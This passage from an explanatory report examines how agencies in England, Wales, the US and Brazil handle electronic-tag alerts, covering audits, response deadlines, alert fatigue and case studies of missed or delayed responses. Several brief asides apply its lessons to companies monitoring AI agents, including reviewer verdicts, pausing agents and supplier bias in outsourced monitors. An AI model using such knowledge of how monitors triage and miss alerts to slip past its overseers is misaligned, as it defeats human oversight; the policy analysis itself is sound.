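| Curfew or zone alert | Location error, missed bus | The wearer ignored the condition |

As the National Audit Office describes it, the official total of unmonitored people combines those who removed their tags, those who failed to charge them, those whose tags broke and those who have not yet been fitted with one. Software errors also trigger alerts. A review for the ministry estimated that they cause between 3% and 10% of all alerts, but it could only put the yearly number of alerts between 530,000 and 3 million. Software errors could therefore cause anywhere from about 16,000 to 300,000 alerts a year.

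The best evidence is often on the tag. An examiner can see whether the strap is cut or worn, and may be able to recover stored positions. But Serco collects only around 60% of tagging equipment after an order ends, and the tags of people who have disappeared are presumably among the hardest to get back.

Intent is also hard to infer from a single event. A man who lets his tag's battery run out once probably forgot to charge it, but if it runs out every Friday night, he may be doing it deliberately. Some cases fall in between, such as a wearer who doesn't plan to break his curfew but has stopped caring whether the tag works.

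The distinction matters because threatening people with prison does little if they cannot remember to charge a battery, and reminders do little about a wearer who has left town.

A reminder can, however, help staff tell evasion from neglect and faults. In an invented example, 205 tags stop reporting in a week, 200 through neglect or faults and 5 through evasion. If staff chased all of them, only about 2% of their visits would find an evader. If a phone call or automatic message first restored contact in 90% of the innocent cases and none of the others, staff would have 25 cases left, and a fifth of them would be evasion. The effect is similar to that of the second signal discussed earlier, and it has the same drawback, which is that evaders gain time while staff wait for a reply.

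The US standard already requires a simple version, in which a tag with a low battery warns its wearer by sound or vibration. In England and Wales, officials have a prototype that would tell wearers about a breach in near real time so that they can correct it themselves. If a man has lost track of time at a friend's house, such an alert might end the violation hours before any official could.

### What wearers say about complying

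Wearers can describe motives that do not appear in the data. The *Electronic monitoring briefing* from Nacro, a charity that supports people with criminal records, collects the experiences of people who have been on a tag. One member of Nacro's discussion group said, "When I came off tag I went back to crime the next day." The member had asked to keep the tag after the end of their licence, the period of supervision that follows prison, but probation did not allow it.

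This wearer evidently found the tag helpful. It may have deterred them, given them an excuse to stay in when friends called, or simply provided a routine. If they were afraid of the penalty, the effect should fade once they find out that nobody responds to alerts, but if they wanted a reason to stay at home, the tag could keep working for some time even when nobody was checking.

One person's account cannot show which is more common, and someone who took part in a charity's discussions may be unusually cooperative. People who removed their tags and vanished are unlikely to have taken part. Nacro's (2025) evidence to a House of Lords committee also drew on a survey of people it supports who had been tagged. Nacro accepted that tagging has an important role but argued that it must not replace one-to-one human support.

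That argument matters in practice when contact is lost. The monitoring centre can tell only that the tag has stopped reporting, but a probation officer who knows the wearer may know that he has moved in with his sister, that her flat has no mobile signal or that the electricity has been cut off.

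## Audits of how agencies handle alerts

A probation officer who knows a wearer may be able to explain a lost signal with one phone call, but only if the officer receives the alert and has time to call. The National Audit Office tried to find out how well the authorities in England and Wales respond to alerts. For its July 2026 report, its staff read more than 800 documents, held 33 interviews and visited a probation centre, Serco's offices and a police station. They learned a lot about how alerts enter the system but much less about what happens to them afterwards.

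### A thousand alerts in England and Wales

Serco's staff must review every alert. Between 10% and 50% of alerts lead to a breach pack. Only 20% to 27% of these packs have a recorded outcome, and nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action". The table applies these shares to 1,000 alerts. One column uses the lowest estimate at each step, and the other uses the highest.

| Step | Lowest shares | Highest shares |
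|---|---|---|
| Alerts that Serco's staff review | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts that come from software errors | 30 | 100 |
| Alerts that lead to a breach pack | 100 | 500 |
| Packs with a recorded outcome | 20 | 135 |
| Packs recorded as "no further action" | about 10 | about 65 |
| Packs recorded as leading to some action | about 10 | about 70 |
| Packs with no recorded outcome | 80 | 365 |

A pack with no recorded outcome may still have led to action. An officer may have arrested the wearer without telling Serco, or may have glanced at the pack and put it aside, and the record would be blank in both cases. If nobody acted on any of the packs without an outcome, only 10% to 14% of all packs led to action. If somebody acted on every one of them, the figure is close to 90%. The data therefore can't show whether agencies ignore most breaches or pursue nearly all of them.

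The packs with a recorded outcome may not be typical either. An arrest creates paperwork, so officers may be more likely to report back after making one. But "no further action" is quick to enter and clears a case from the list.

An alert can be correct even when the outcome is "no further action". An officer can believe that a man was out for 40 minutes and still decide not to arrest him. Serco's staff may likewise discard some alerts because the violation was trivial. Nobody can therefore calculate the tags' precision from these figures.

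Staff discard between 500 and 900 of every 1,000 alerts, and software errors account for at most 100 of those. At least 400 must have other causes, such as a lost signal or a permitted trip to hospital. Better software would reduce the reviewers' unproductive work, but most of it would remain.

It is hard to judge how much work these alerts create, or to plan staffing for them, because the estimated total ranges from 530,000 to 3 million a year. With about 28,700 people tagged, that would mean one alert per wearer every 20 days at the low end and one every three or four days at the high end. If each alert took five minutes to check, Serco would need somewhere between about 28 and 156 full-time reviewers.

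When outcomes go unreported, reviewers also can't learn from them. Serco finds out whether a pack was useful only if the official who receives it reports the decision. Otherwise, its staff could send the same kind of useless pack every week without knowing it.

A company that monitors AI agents has less excuse for this, since it usually employs both the reviewers and the engineers who act on their findings. It could require reviewers to record a verdict and a reason before closing an alert. Reviewers in a hurry might pick the first reason listed, so the company would also need to check a sample of closed alerts.

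### Up to 53 hours to send the details

Serco's contract divides time into monitoring days that start at 7am. When a monitoring day ends, Serco has until 10am to notify officials of any breach that occurred in it, and until noon the following day to send a breach pack with the details. If a wearer enters an exclusion zone at 6:50am, Serco has about 29 hours to send the pack. If he enters at 7:10am, the breach falls into the next monitoring day and Serco has nearly 53 hours.

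For the man who left his mother's flat at 9pm on Monday, the first notification could arrive 13 hours later, at 10am on Tuesday, when he would probably be back.

Serco is usually faster than its contract requires. In February 2026 it sent packs an average of 20 hours after receiving an alert, according to the National Audit Office, and it met the deadline for about 96% of the breach information it sent to outside officials that month. Its record was much worse during the changeover to the new service. In most months between August 2024 and July 2025, it sent fewer than half of its breach notifications within the time the full contract would have allowed.

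The police have no deadline for responding to a breach. The Ministry of Justice cannot simply set one, because the police are operationally independent. Forces have also not agreed on how to prioritise breaches. Probation has few time limits. Under national guidance, administrative staff should prompt their colleagues if a breach has no recorded outcome after five days.

In its 2022 strategy, the ministry promised a more responsive system but did not define how quickly officials should respond. Some people the auditors interviewed expected the police or probation to act immediately after a breach. A judge who shared that expectation might grant bail to someone they would otherwise hold in custody.

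An audit in Mississippi found a response time of 56 minutes against a standard of 20 minutes. That figure may not cover the same steps as Serco's 20 hours, so it doesn't prove that Mississippi is faster. But auditors could identify the delay as a failure because Mississippi had a standard, whereas English police forces have no target time for acting on a breach pack.

The English timetable makes more sense if a breach pack is mainly meant to prove a past violation to a court, because evidence takes time to gather and a day's delay seldom makes it worthless.

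Officials also disagree about how much information they need. Police told auditors that early breach information used to contain too little detail for them to re-arrest anyone, though it has improved. Probation staff at one office complained that packs were often long and difficult to interpret. A short message may not contain enough detail to justify an arrest, but a full file takes longer to arrive, and the wearer may have gone home by then.

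AI companies can avoid much of this conflict by pausing an agent on weak evidence and gathering the rest during the pause. The police can't do the same with a person, because even a brief arrest is a serious matter.

### Too few people to respond

More complete packs would not help much if probation staff had no time to read them. Probation was short of about 2,200 full-time staff in March 2026, and its representatives told the National Audit Office that responses to tagging breaches were often late or did not happen. The prison and probation service expected the shortage to fall to about 1,500 by September and 600 by January 2027.

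The Sentencing Act 2026, which keeps more offenders out of prison, will increase the work of the police. The Ministry of Justice estimates that they will have to deal with about 4,200 additional bail breaches a year that end in custody, or 11 to 12 a day. Police chiefs put the cost of the tagging changes at around £20 million a year, for which forces have received no extra money.

Officers also doubt that their effort achieves much. They told auditors that courts often respond to a bail breach by imposing the same conditions again. Neither the ministry nor the courts service routinely analyses court outcomes in a way that would confirm this. If the officers are right, it makes sense for a busy sergeant to take no action on many breach packs, because each would take several hours of an officer's time and leave the wearer under the same conditions.

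The auditors saw little sign that anyone sorted the serious cases from the rest. At one police force, breaches in which high-risk offenders went unmonitored for long periods often appeared to receive similar treatment to short gaps and technical faults. Police have discretion to handle breaches differently, but that discretion is of limited use when officers must first read everything to find the serious cases.

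Nobody is responsible for the whole chain. Many front-line staff did not know how to report a problem that crossed from one organisation to another, and progress often depended on goodwill. The prison and probation service could watch Serco closely because their contract included 14 performance measures and financial penalties. It had no such power over the police or the courts, so it measured the part of the system it could control. Serco met all 14 targets in March 2026, but this is little indication of whether a breach led to any action.

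### The joint inspection

Probation and police inspectors, working as the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates, published a report on tagging on 29 October 2026. One part of their work examined how police respond when someone on bail breaches tagging conditions, including how they assess risk and whether they keep victims informed. The other part looked at people serving community sentences or released from prison.

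Their findings on fitting tags matter here because an untagged person produces no alerts. Inspectors looked at 180 cases. EconoTimes reports that about one person in five waited more than two weeks for equipment, and in nearly one case in ten, nobody had assigned any even five months after monitoring should have started. Weaknesses that inspectors had found in 2022 remained. The report made 30 recommendations to police leaders, the ministry and the prison and probation service, most due within a year.

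The same article retells a Guardian story about a woman who did some of the monitoring herself. She reported two breaches by her former partner, who had attacked her, and each time he went back to prison for 56 days. He came out again in October 2026 without the location tag that a police officer had told her he would wear. One case cannot show that officials generally respond better to victims than to tags. But a report from a frightened person who can say what happened is much easier to act on than a message that a device has moved, and far fewer false alerts come with it.

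### The Metropolitan Police and the one-hour rule

In October 2026 London's Metropolitan Police, the country's largest force, decided to act on fewer minor tag breaches. Black Country Radio's *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*, which carries a Sky News report, describes a pilot that will run until spring 2027. Officers will not act on a curfew breach or a flat battery that lasts less than an hour unless the wearer poses a particular risk to the public. The government says the pilot covers people on court bail.

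Officers must still review these breaches, so the pilot saves them only the work of enforcement. The force expects it to reduce the breaches that require police action by more than 15%. Its commissioner says officers deal with over 100 tag breaches a day. If the expected cut applied to all of them, at least 15 a day would no longer require police action.

The true number of breach packs in England and Wales is probably well above 53,000 a year, the bottom of the official ranges. The commissioner's figure of 100 a day amounts to more than 36,500 breaches a year in London alone. That would be over two-thirds of the 53,000, though London has only roughly 15% of the population. The comparison holds unless the commissioner was counting something other than breach packs.

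The case for the pilot is fairly strong. Some short absences are innocent, such as a hospital visit or a few steps beyond the edge of the property. Domestic abusers and other high-risk wearers still get priority. If courts were going to send most of the others home with the same conditions anyway, the public loses little when police stop arresting them, and officers can spend the time on people who breach persistently.

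Still, an hour is long enough to commit a serious crime, and wearers who know the limit can stay just under it. The force would need to count the short breaches as well as the enforced ones. It also matters whether anyone adds up a wearer's repeated short absences. The prison and probation service planned to settle a policy on "accumulated time violation" for court bail during 2026, which could do this if it works as its name suggests.

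The Metropolitan Police has at least chosen openly which breaches to leave unanswered. Other forces with too few officers must also leave some unanswered. Where they have no rule, the choice presumably depends on who is on duty and how busy the night is.

### American agencies and the causes of alerts

Federal courts in the United States have almost the opposite problem from the English police. Their officers investigate "key alerts", which may indicate a violation, immediately and at any hour. *Pretrial Supervision* (2023), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, examined what this requires of the officers. From 2018 to 2022, about a quarter of the people federal courts released before trial had to use a location device.

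GAO surveyed the chiefs of all 93 district offices and received 79 replies. Failed satellite or mobile connections could trigger alerts, and many alerts arrived outside working hours. An officer might get up at 3am and find that the wearer was asleep in a building with poor reception. Of the people on monitoring, 92% faced no new criminal charges while under supervision. They may have broken other conditions, but the figure suggests that relatively few of these urgent investigations involved a new crime.

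The courts' central administration could not say how often alerts woke officers unnecessarily, because it did not fully collect data on the alerts' underlying causes. It also did not track how long officers spent on alerts. GAO recommended that it collect both kinds of data, look for common causes, and use the results to decide how many officers each district needs.

All four recommendations were still open in December 2025. The administration was waiting for a new case management system, which a few districts had just begun to use and which it expected to reach the rest in 2027. Officers in those districts must now choose a finding for every tamper alert:

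- verified tampering with the equipment
- an unintentional cause linked to the wearer, such as accidental damage or medical need
- something the officer did
- an environmental cause
- a violation other than tampering, such as moving equipment without permission

These categories improve on "true" and "false". If a builder damages his strap at work, the alert is true because the strap is damaged, but he has done nothing wrong. A warning letter would not prevent the next alert, but a sturdier strap might. If most alerts in a district had environmental causes, the administration could press its supplier for better equipment instead of asking officers to be more vigilant.

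The administration plans to extend the system to other key alerts after testing it on tamper alerts. It has moved slowly, partly to avoid giving busy officers more data to enter. The concern is fair, but without the data the administration cannot show which alerts waste officers' time.

The monthly "Time to Close" report already shows how long alerts stay open, but not how much work they require. An alert may stay open for three hours while an officer waits for a call back and spends only ten minutes on it, or it may take the officer all three hours to drive out and replace the tag. The time an alert stays open helps a manager find slow responses, and the time spent working on it shows how many officers the district needs.

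Large volumes of alerts have been a known problem in American tagging since at least 2013, when the Associated Press counted 256,408 alarms in a single month for 26,343 people, or nearly ten each. The estimates for England and Wales come to between one and a half and nearly nine per wearer per month. Equipment has changed since 2013 and agencies define an alarm in different ways, so the figures don't show whether the problem has improved or worsened.

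### What false alerts cost the wearer

Audits mostly measure the staff time that alerts take, but alerts can also harm the wearer. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism reported in 2018 that tag malfunctions had led to unnecessary jailings in the state. A person jailed for a weekend because of a bad signal may lose their job, and the agency may still record that it responded promptly.

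Monitoring can make it harder to find a job even when the equipment works. Federal defenders told GAO that some companies may not hire people on monitoring because their schedules are restricted or the device is visible. Frequent alerts would presumably make employers more reluctant, since a worker may have to step outside to recover a signal or explain himself to an officer.

A faster response could increase this harm. An officer with 20 minutes to act has little time to find out whether a strap has been cut or is just worn out, and detaining the wearer first and investigating later may be the safest choice for the officer's career. Agencies that want both speed and fairness need a first response that does little damage if the alert is false, such as a phone call.

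### Comparing the remedies

Agencies have tried or proposed four main ways to cope with the volume of alerts. Each saves work at a different point and has a different weakness.

| Remedy | Example | What it saves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central triage | Serco's staff review every alert before officials see anything | Officials never have to consider 50% to 90% of alerts | Reviewers know little about the wearer |
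| Risk ranking | The Metropolitan Police puts domestic abusers first | Time spent on low-risk cases | Someone may have ranked a dangerous wearer too low |
| Prompting the wearer | A planned system would warn wearers of a breach in near real time | Packs for breaches that wearers quickly correct | Wearers may learn to ignore the warnings |
| Dropping minor alerts | The Metropolitan Police takes no action on most breaches under an hour | Over 15% of the breaches that require police action | Short violations lose their penalty |

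Central triage already removes far more alerts than any of the others, yet officials still feel overwhelmed. Serco's incentives may be part of the reason. Its contract measures whether it sends breach packs on time, not whether anyone finds them useful. Serco can expect an inquiry if it fails to report a man who then hurts someone, but it loses only the labour of preparing a pack if it sends the police a pointless one. A cautious reviewer will therefore send doubtful cases on. The prison and probation service planned to write quality standards for the packs in 2026, which might correct some of this. An AI company that buys a monitor from an outside supplier should expect the same bias if it judges the supplier only on missed violations.

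Officials were also exploring whether the tagging service could take enforcement action over minor breaches itself. This would remove a handover and save probation officers some work. But it would also give a private contractor more power over the people it monitors, and it would have to judge which breaches were minor without knowing much about the person.

Probation has also taken the opposite approach and put more knowledge near the end of the chain. Since 2023 it has spent up to £8 million a year on 183 specialist tagging posts. A national tool giving probation officers direct access to tagging data was due to follow in autumn 2026, so that an officer could see, for example, that a wearer was ten metres from his front door without waiting for a pack.

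Risk ranking looks cheap by comparison, and the National Audit Office recommends that the authorities consider it across the whole system. The contract currently provides a fast response for about 100 "specials" and a single slower one for more than 28,000 other people, so a man awaiting trial for stalking can get the same response as a man awaiting trial for shoplifting. Even three or four risk levels would be an improvement, provided that someone updates a wearer's level when their circumstances change.

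Prompting the wearer is the only one of the four that could shorten the violation. The others help officials reach the right case sooner, but under the current timetable they would still reach it the next day. With prompts, though, false alerts would move the alert fatigue from the reviewer to the wearer. A man at home in bed who gets a message every other night telling him to go home will soon stop reading the messages.

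No published results compare breaches or crimes before and after any of these remedies began. The Metropolitan Police pilot could produce such results if the force records what happens after the breaches it ignores. Results for the warning system for wearers may take longer, because developers paused work on the prototype until June 2026. The system had no rollout date, although a scheme to release prisoners earlier and tag most of them was due to start in September.

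## Case reports of alerts that were answered late or not at all

When prosecutors charge a wearer with a serious crime, courts, inspectors and journalists check the monitoring log to find out who saw each alert and what they did about it. Audits rarely establish this. The National Audit Office could not say what happened to most breach packs in England, but the Chicago records show nearly to the hour when one man's alerts arrived before an attack in November 2025.

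The table follows six cases from alert to action. The two Chicago crimes are allegations.

| Case | Alerts | Review and escalation | Who could act | What they did | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Reed, Chicago, 2025 | Five curfew violations in nine days | Court staff logged them but did not tell prosecutors | Judge, police | Nothing before the attack | Escalation |
| Alphanso Talley, Chicago, 2026 | Violations, then a dead battery | The case reached a judge | Judge, sheriff, police | Judge issued a warrant, with no recorded follow-up | Action |
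| David Renz, Syracuse, 2013 | 46 in nine weeks | Officers had asked not to hear about brief alerts | Probation officers, court | At most, a spoken warning | Review |
| Evan Ebel, Colorado, 2013 | Tampering | An officer took five days to check | Parole officers | Warrant after two killings | Review |
| Phillip Garrido, California, 2009 | Signal loss, tampering | Parole agents did not follow them up | Parole agents | Nothing | Review |
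| Jair Bolsonaro, Brasília, 2025 | Tampering | The monitoring centre told the court overnight | Supreme Court judge | Arrest about six hours later | None |

### Chicago, November 2025

The sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago, ran the county's electronic monitoring for decades, using deputies who could make arrests. On 1 April 2025, the chief judge's office took over all new cases and gave them to its Adult Probation Department, whose officers cannot arrest anyone.

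Putting one agency in charge was reasonable, because a review for Cook County (2022) had found that the courts and the sheriff communicated too poorly for the programme to perform acceptably. But the move replaced one awkward handover with another, because the staff who checked the conditions now worked for the judges who set them, while the people who could make an arrest worked elsewhere.

Circuit Court of Cook County's *Office of the Chief Judge Addresses Electronic Monitoring Procedures Following Recent Incident* reports that about 8,500 alerts arrived each week under the new system, and that a monitoring centre looked at each one first. Staff had 72 hours to report a major violation, such as removing a tag, to the court and the prosecutor. Less serious alerts waited until the wearer's next court date. Staff could call the police only if they saw a clear threat to public safety.

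The programme had 2,000 to 2,500 people on a given day, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Cook County chief judge announces review of electronic monitoring program*. That works out to about one alert per person every two days. Spending five minutes on each alert would take about 20 full-time staff.

The court had also been sending "escalated" alerts, which indicate prolonged or serious violations, to the State's Attorney's Office, the county's prosecutors. It paused this before the attack and says it did so because the prosecutors had raised concerns about the volume. State's Attorney Eileen O'Neill Burke disputes that her office asked for a pause, according to Particle News' *New Cook County chief judge orders urgent review of electronic monitoring program*. Whoever was responsible, the pause was a crude remedy, because it stopped all escalated alerts from reaching the lawyers who could ask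 a judge to revoke someone's release. The court could have sent only the alerts about people charged with violence, for example.

Lawrence Reed joined the programme on 22 August. Prosecutors had wanted to keep him in jail on a charge of knocking a social worker unconscious in a hospital's psychiatric ward, but a judge released him with a tag. Fox News' *Chicago train attack suspect repeatedly violated curfew movement restrictions records show*, which WRGA News republished, reports from the log that Reed could leave home during set hours on Sundays, Tuesdays and Saturdays. He violated these restrictions on 9 November, overnight on 12–13 and 14–15 November, and again on 15 November. Some of the violations produced escalated alerts.

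17 November was a Monday, so Reed had no permitted hours. *Family IDs woman set on fire on CTA* (Cauguiran, 2025) reported that an alert went out just after noon. According to a federal affidavit, at about 9pm he poured petrol over Bethany MaGee, a 26-year-old passenger on a Blue Line train, and set her on fire. She survived with severe burns. Reed's monitoring continued to produce alerts for about three hours after the attack, and police arrested him the next morning.

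The equipment worked in this case. The monitoring centre received warnings over eight days but had no routine way to pass them to anyone who would act before Reed's next court date. Prosecutors say they learned of the violations only after the attack, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Would the new rules have stopped the attack?

A new chief judge, Charles Beach, took office in December and changed the rules in January 2026. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Circuit Court Strengthens Electronic Monitoring Oversight and Response Protocols* explains that an absence had previously become a major violation only after 48 hours. The new rules cut this to three hours on weekdays, and a judge would review every major violation within 24 hours. The sheriff also agreed to serve the resulting warrants faster.

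If Reed stayed out from noon on the Monday of the attack, his absence would have become a major violation at noon on Wednesday under the old rules. If the 72 hours for reporting ran from then, the court might not have heard about it until noon on Saturday. Under the new rules, it would have become a major violation at 3pm on Monday, and a judge would have reviewed it by 3pm on Tuesday. The attack took place at 9pm on Monday, so even the new deadline for review would have been 18 hours too late.

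They could have helped only through the earlier violations. If Reed's absence on the night of 12 November lasted three hours, a judge would have had the case by the 14th, three days before the attack. The judge might then have jailed him or sent him home with a warning. The new threshold might not have applied even on the day of the attack. Isabel Miller (2026), in *Roundup*, quotes a CBS report that it was unclear whether Reed had been in violation for three hours by then.

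The reform still makes sense, because a wearer who breaks curfew four times in a week gives officials several chances to intervene. But it only helps catch a pattern of violations, and stopping someone on the night of a violation would require a person who can go out and find him.

### A warrant that nobody served

Alphanso Talley was awaiting trial for an armed carjacking when he received a tag on 11 December 2025. FOX 32 Chicago's *Nearly 1 in 12 defendants on ankle monitors in Chicago* says that the tag registered two violations within three days in early March. Talley did not charge the tag, its battery died, and on 11 March a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. ABC7 Chicago's *Swedish Hospital shooting* found no record that anyone followed up on the warrant.

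The warrant was still active about six weeks later, in late April, when Talley allegedly robbed a shop. Police arrested him and took him to a hospital for a scan. Prosecutors say he shot two officers there, killing one of them, John Bartholomew.

The Washington Times reports that court staff had not applied the new rules to Talley. That may have caused a delay of several days in early March, but it does not explain the six weeks after the judge acted. Court staff could not make the arrest themselves, and *How Hundreds Of Accused Criminals Went Missing In Democrat State* (Berrien) notes that no dedicated system determined which agency would. Talley was already in custody at the time of the shooting, so the case involves failures both to find him and to hold him safely.

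### Did absences rise, or did the court get better at finding them?

After the shooting, Beach's office published figures on people who were "AWOL" (absent without leave). CBS News Chicago's *8% of people on electronic monitoring in Cook County are AWOL* reports that 8% of the 3,048 people on the programme were unaccounted for in May. ABC7 Chicago's *8% of people on electronic monitoring in Cook County are AWOL* (2026) reports that the share was 4% before the January rules, but under a looser definition.

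The Circuit Court of Cook County attributed the increase to better detection. It had started counting absences of three to 48 hours, which it previously left out, and judges had started reviewing violations at weekends. By this argument, more people running away should also have led to more alarms, but the company that supplies the tags had recorded no matching rise in the total.

The alarm figures are weak evidence of how many people abscond. Low batteries cause the largest group of violations, so a hundred extra absconders could easily go unnoticed in the total. A tag with a dead battery also stops sending curfew alerts, while the court counts its wearer as AWOL, so the number of alarms could stay flat or even fall as more people went missing.

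The change of definition is a better argument, but it doesn't easily explain the increase from 4% to 8%, which is about 120 people. The number of people absent at any moment depends on how long each absence lasts. If the newly counted absences lasted 12 hours on average, there would have to be about 240 of them every day to keep 120 people missing at once, which is hard to believe in a programme of 3,048. Far fewer absences would be needed if each lasted weeks, but the old 48-hour rule should already have counted those.

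The court's explanation is more plausible if people stay on the list after they come home. The report described 246 people as AWOL with active warrants, and a warrant can outlast the absence that led to it. Someone who stayed out for four hours in March could still be on the list in May, despite being back at his registered address. The new definition could then explain most of the increase, but many of the "missing" would be easy to find. Rich Miller (2026), in *A question nobody appears to be asking*, wondered why the sheriff and local police had not rounded them up.

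Detection under the January rules cannot easily explain the whole rise, which continued long after January. The share reached nearly 10% at the start of June, according to Berrien. In August, the Cook County State's Attorney's Office's *ICYMI* reported more than 327 people out of about 2,900, or roughly 11%. Burke, whose office published that number, is a prominent critic of the programme, but she took it from the court's own statistics.

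Between May and August the list grew by about 80 people, or six a week. The list grows whenever judges issue warrants faster than police clear them, so this doesn't necessarily mean that more people were absconding. Most likely, the new definition caused much of the original jump and unserved warrants then piled up. The court could test this by recounting the 2026 cases under the old 48-hour rule and publishing how many warrants police serve each week.

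The people on the list also face very different charges. CBS News Chicago's *Nearly one-third of people AWOL from electronic monitoring in Cook County* reports that 32% were charged with violent crimes, while the most common single charge was retail theft. Police with limited time have good reason to start with the violent cases, which they can do if someone sorts the list that way.

### Later cases in the same county

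Faster review did not become routine either. *10x felon escapes from electronic monitoring* (Hecke, 2026) reports that Dwayne Milton, who was awaiting trial for shoplifting, broke his conditions on six consecutive nights before staff told a judge. He was missing for 11 days before the authorities found him in the back yard of the governor's mansion.

On 8 October 2026, a man wearing an ankle monitor allegedly stabbed to death Julian Mobley, a janitor at a Chicago train station. The accused, Chevazz Campbell, was on probation for shoplifting. Hecke (2026) reported in *CTA worker’s killer was on ankle monitor despite repeated violations, prosecutors say* that prosecutors had tried at least four times to revoke that probation over curfew violations.

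Burke blamed a lack of oversight. Coalition to End Money Bond's *State’s Attorney Burke Obscures the Facts to Attack Pretrial Release* (2026) replied that probation staff had alerted the court to every violation, and that a warrant promptly followed when Campbell missed a court date. If so, the court received the alerts and Campbell stayed free anyway. A ranking based on current charges would have put him near the bottom, because his were all for shoplifting. A ranking based on his whole record would also have counted the prison sentence he served for cutting a teenager's throat in 2018.

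The same department runs a faster system for people charged with domestic violence. According to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Adult Probation Electronic Monitoring Program*, staff contact the local police immediately if one of these wearers enters an exclusion zone around a victim's home or workplace. The victim can opt to be warned by phone. Because the court has already identified whom the wearer might hurt, officers can go to the victim instead of searching the city for the wearer. Nobody could have drawn a zone around MaGee, because Reed allegedly chose the victim at random.

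Officials can also act too readily on an alert. WTTW News' *Designed to Reduce Cook County Jail Population* describes Michael Matthews, whom a judge sent back to jail over alleged violations under the sheriff's old programme. His lawyer says home videos showed him asleep in a recliner at the time, and that the judge refused to watch them. She also says his cameras delete footage after 30 days, so he could have provided more if he had known about the allegations sooner. A quick review would help a wearer like Matthews if someone told him about the alert and looked at his evidence.

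### Two filters with opposite gaps

Federal probation officers in Syracuse, New York, were tired of alerts from lost satellite signals, so they asked the monitoring company to contact them only if an alert lasted more than five minutes. They were supervising David Renz, who was awaiting trial on child pornography charges. Caruso and Riccardi, in *AP Impact*, report that officers missed 46 alerts about him in nine weeks. One came in March 2013, when he removed his tag. He then raped a ten-year-old girl and killed her mother.

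A delay is a sensible filter for lost signals, since the problem is usually over once the signal returns. It makes much less sense for tampering, because even a brief alert may mean that the tag is no longer reliable, and someone has to inspect it to find out. The rule also applied to each alert separately, so a wearer could set off five a week without crossing the threshold. Counting alerts per person would have made Renz stand out.

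The filter was only part of the failure. An official review found that officers had not inspected Renz's equipment or recorded the tamper alerts in his file. It also found that the few times they responded, they only told him to stop interfering with the equipment. The office later dismissed or demoted some of its staff. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GPS monitoring alerts overwhelm probation officers*, officers in 12 of the 94 federal court districts had routinely ignored brief alerts, and federal court officials ordered them to stop.

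The corrections department in Orange County, Florida, turned off all immediate alerts except those for attempts to remove a tag. Bessman Okafor, who was awaiting trial for a home invasion, kept his tag on and broke his curfew 53 times in a month without any response. Prosecutors say that during one of those violations, in September 2012, he shot three people, killing a 19-year-old who was due to testify against him.

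Syracuse would have noticed a long absence but not a brief tamper alert, and Orange County the reverse. Both agencies had cut their alerts to a number they could handle, but neither seems to have reviewed the discarded ones later, for example through a weekly list of the wearers with the most alerts. Such a list would have been too slow for an emergency, but Okafor's violations went on for a month and Renz's for nine weeks, which left time for a weekly review.

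### Five days in Colorado, and years in California

Evan Ebel was on parole in Colorado in March 2013 when his tag sent a tamper alert. An officer took five days to check where he was. By the time officials issued a warrant, Ebel had killed Nathan Leon, who delivered pizzas, and Tom Clements, the head of the state's prisons. He died soon afterwards in a shootout with police in Texas.

Colorado's 212 parole officers were overloaded, but the state had roughly 600 tamper alerts in six months, fewer than three per officer. The officers could have answered them all quickly if someone had separated them from other alerts.

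After the killings, the state began to require a response to tamper alerts within two hours. A spokeswoman said officers could not respond that quickly to every alert, the Durango Herald reported. A tag may send a tamper alert because staff are removing it at an appointment to replace the battery. Even so, the two-hour rule adds little work, since each officer gets only three tamper alerts every six months.

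Phillip Garrido kidnapped 11-year-old Jaycee Dugard in 1991 and held her for 18 years, mostly in a concealed area behind his house in California. He was on parole at the time, and towards the end he wore a location tag. Parole agents were supposed to review the tag's data after the fact. In a 2009 report, the state's Inspector General criticised them for not following up the tag's alerts and for missing many other signs that something was wrong.

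Better handling of the alerts might have led an agent to search the property. But the tag could not detect the crime, because Garrido was committing it at home, where he was allowed to be. The case ended in August 2009 after two campus police employees in Berkeley became suspicious of Garrido and the two girls with him, and one of the employees called his parole agent.

### A six-hour response in Brasília

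Jair Bolsonaro, the former president of Brazil, was under house arrest in November 2025 while he appealed against a 27-year sentence for plotting a coup. Shortly after midnight on 22 November, his tag registered tampering. The monitoring centre notified the Supreme Court during the night. Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered Bolsonaro's detention, and federal police arrested him at about 6am.

Ebel's officer also had a tamper alert, so better information does not explain the difference. In Brasília, police were already guarding Bolsonaro's house, and one judge knew the case thoroughly and could order an arrest at once. The police had also already asked for his detention because they feared that a vigil his supporters had planned outside his home could help him escape. Bolsonaro denied that he had meant to flee and blamed the effects of medication.

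No court could give 3,000 wearers this much attention, but it could give it to a few dozen if it decided in advance who they were and who would act on their alerts at night. Serco's contract in England provides this to some extent for the "specials".

### Hindsight and the cases nobody hears about

All the cases except Bolsonaro's became well known because someone suffered serious harm. Ignored alerts are far more common than such cases. In Tennessee, auditors examined 68 offenders whose tags had produced 11,347 alerts in ten months, and found that officers had failed to clear or confirm 80% of them. In Los Angeles County, officers responded to none of the 135 alerts in one overnight log, and one offender went untracked for 45 days. Yet the Los Angeles Times took its examples of disaster from New York and Colorado. Cases that became known because of the harm can show how responses to alerts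 fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often those failures lead to harm.

Hindsight also makes the important alert look obvious. The monitoring centre received about 1,200 alerts on an average day, and roughly 10,000 had arrived between Reed's first violation on 9 November and his alert at noon on the 17th. To judge whether staff should have picked him out, we would need to know how many other wearers had a similar record that week and hurt nobody. If there were two, arresting all three would seem reasonable, but if there were 200, the court would have had to jail 200 people who posed no such danger to stop one attack.

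According to the coalition's reply in the Campbell case, 94% of people released before trial since Illinois abolished cash bail have faced no new charge for a violent crime while they waited. But the figure covers everyone released, whether or not they wore a tag. Judges presumably order tags for people they worry about more, so the share could be lower among people who wear them.

Successful responses are also missing from these case reports. If officers had taken Reed back to court on 13 November and a judge had jailed him, the log would contain an ordinary curfew violation and no journalist would have asked for it. The cases also can't show that the tag made matters worse. Supporters of tagging told Caruso and Riccardi that many of the accused would probably have been free on bail or parole anyway, with no record of where they went.

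## Experiments on people who answer alarms

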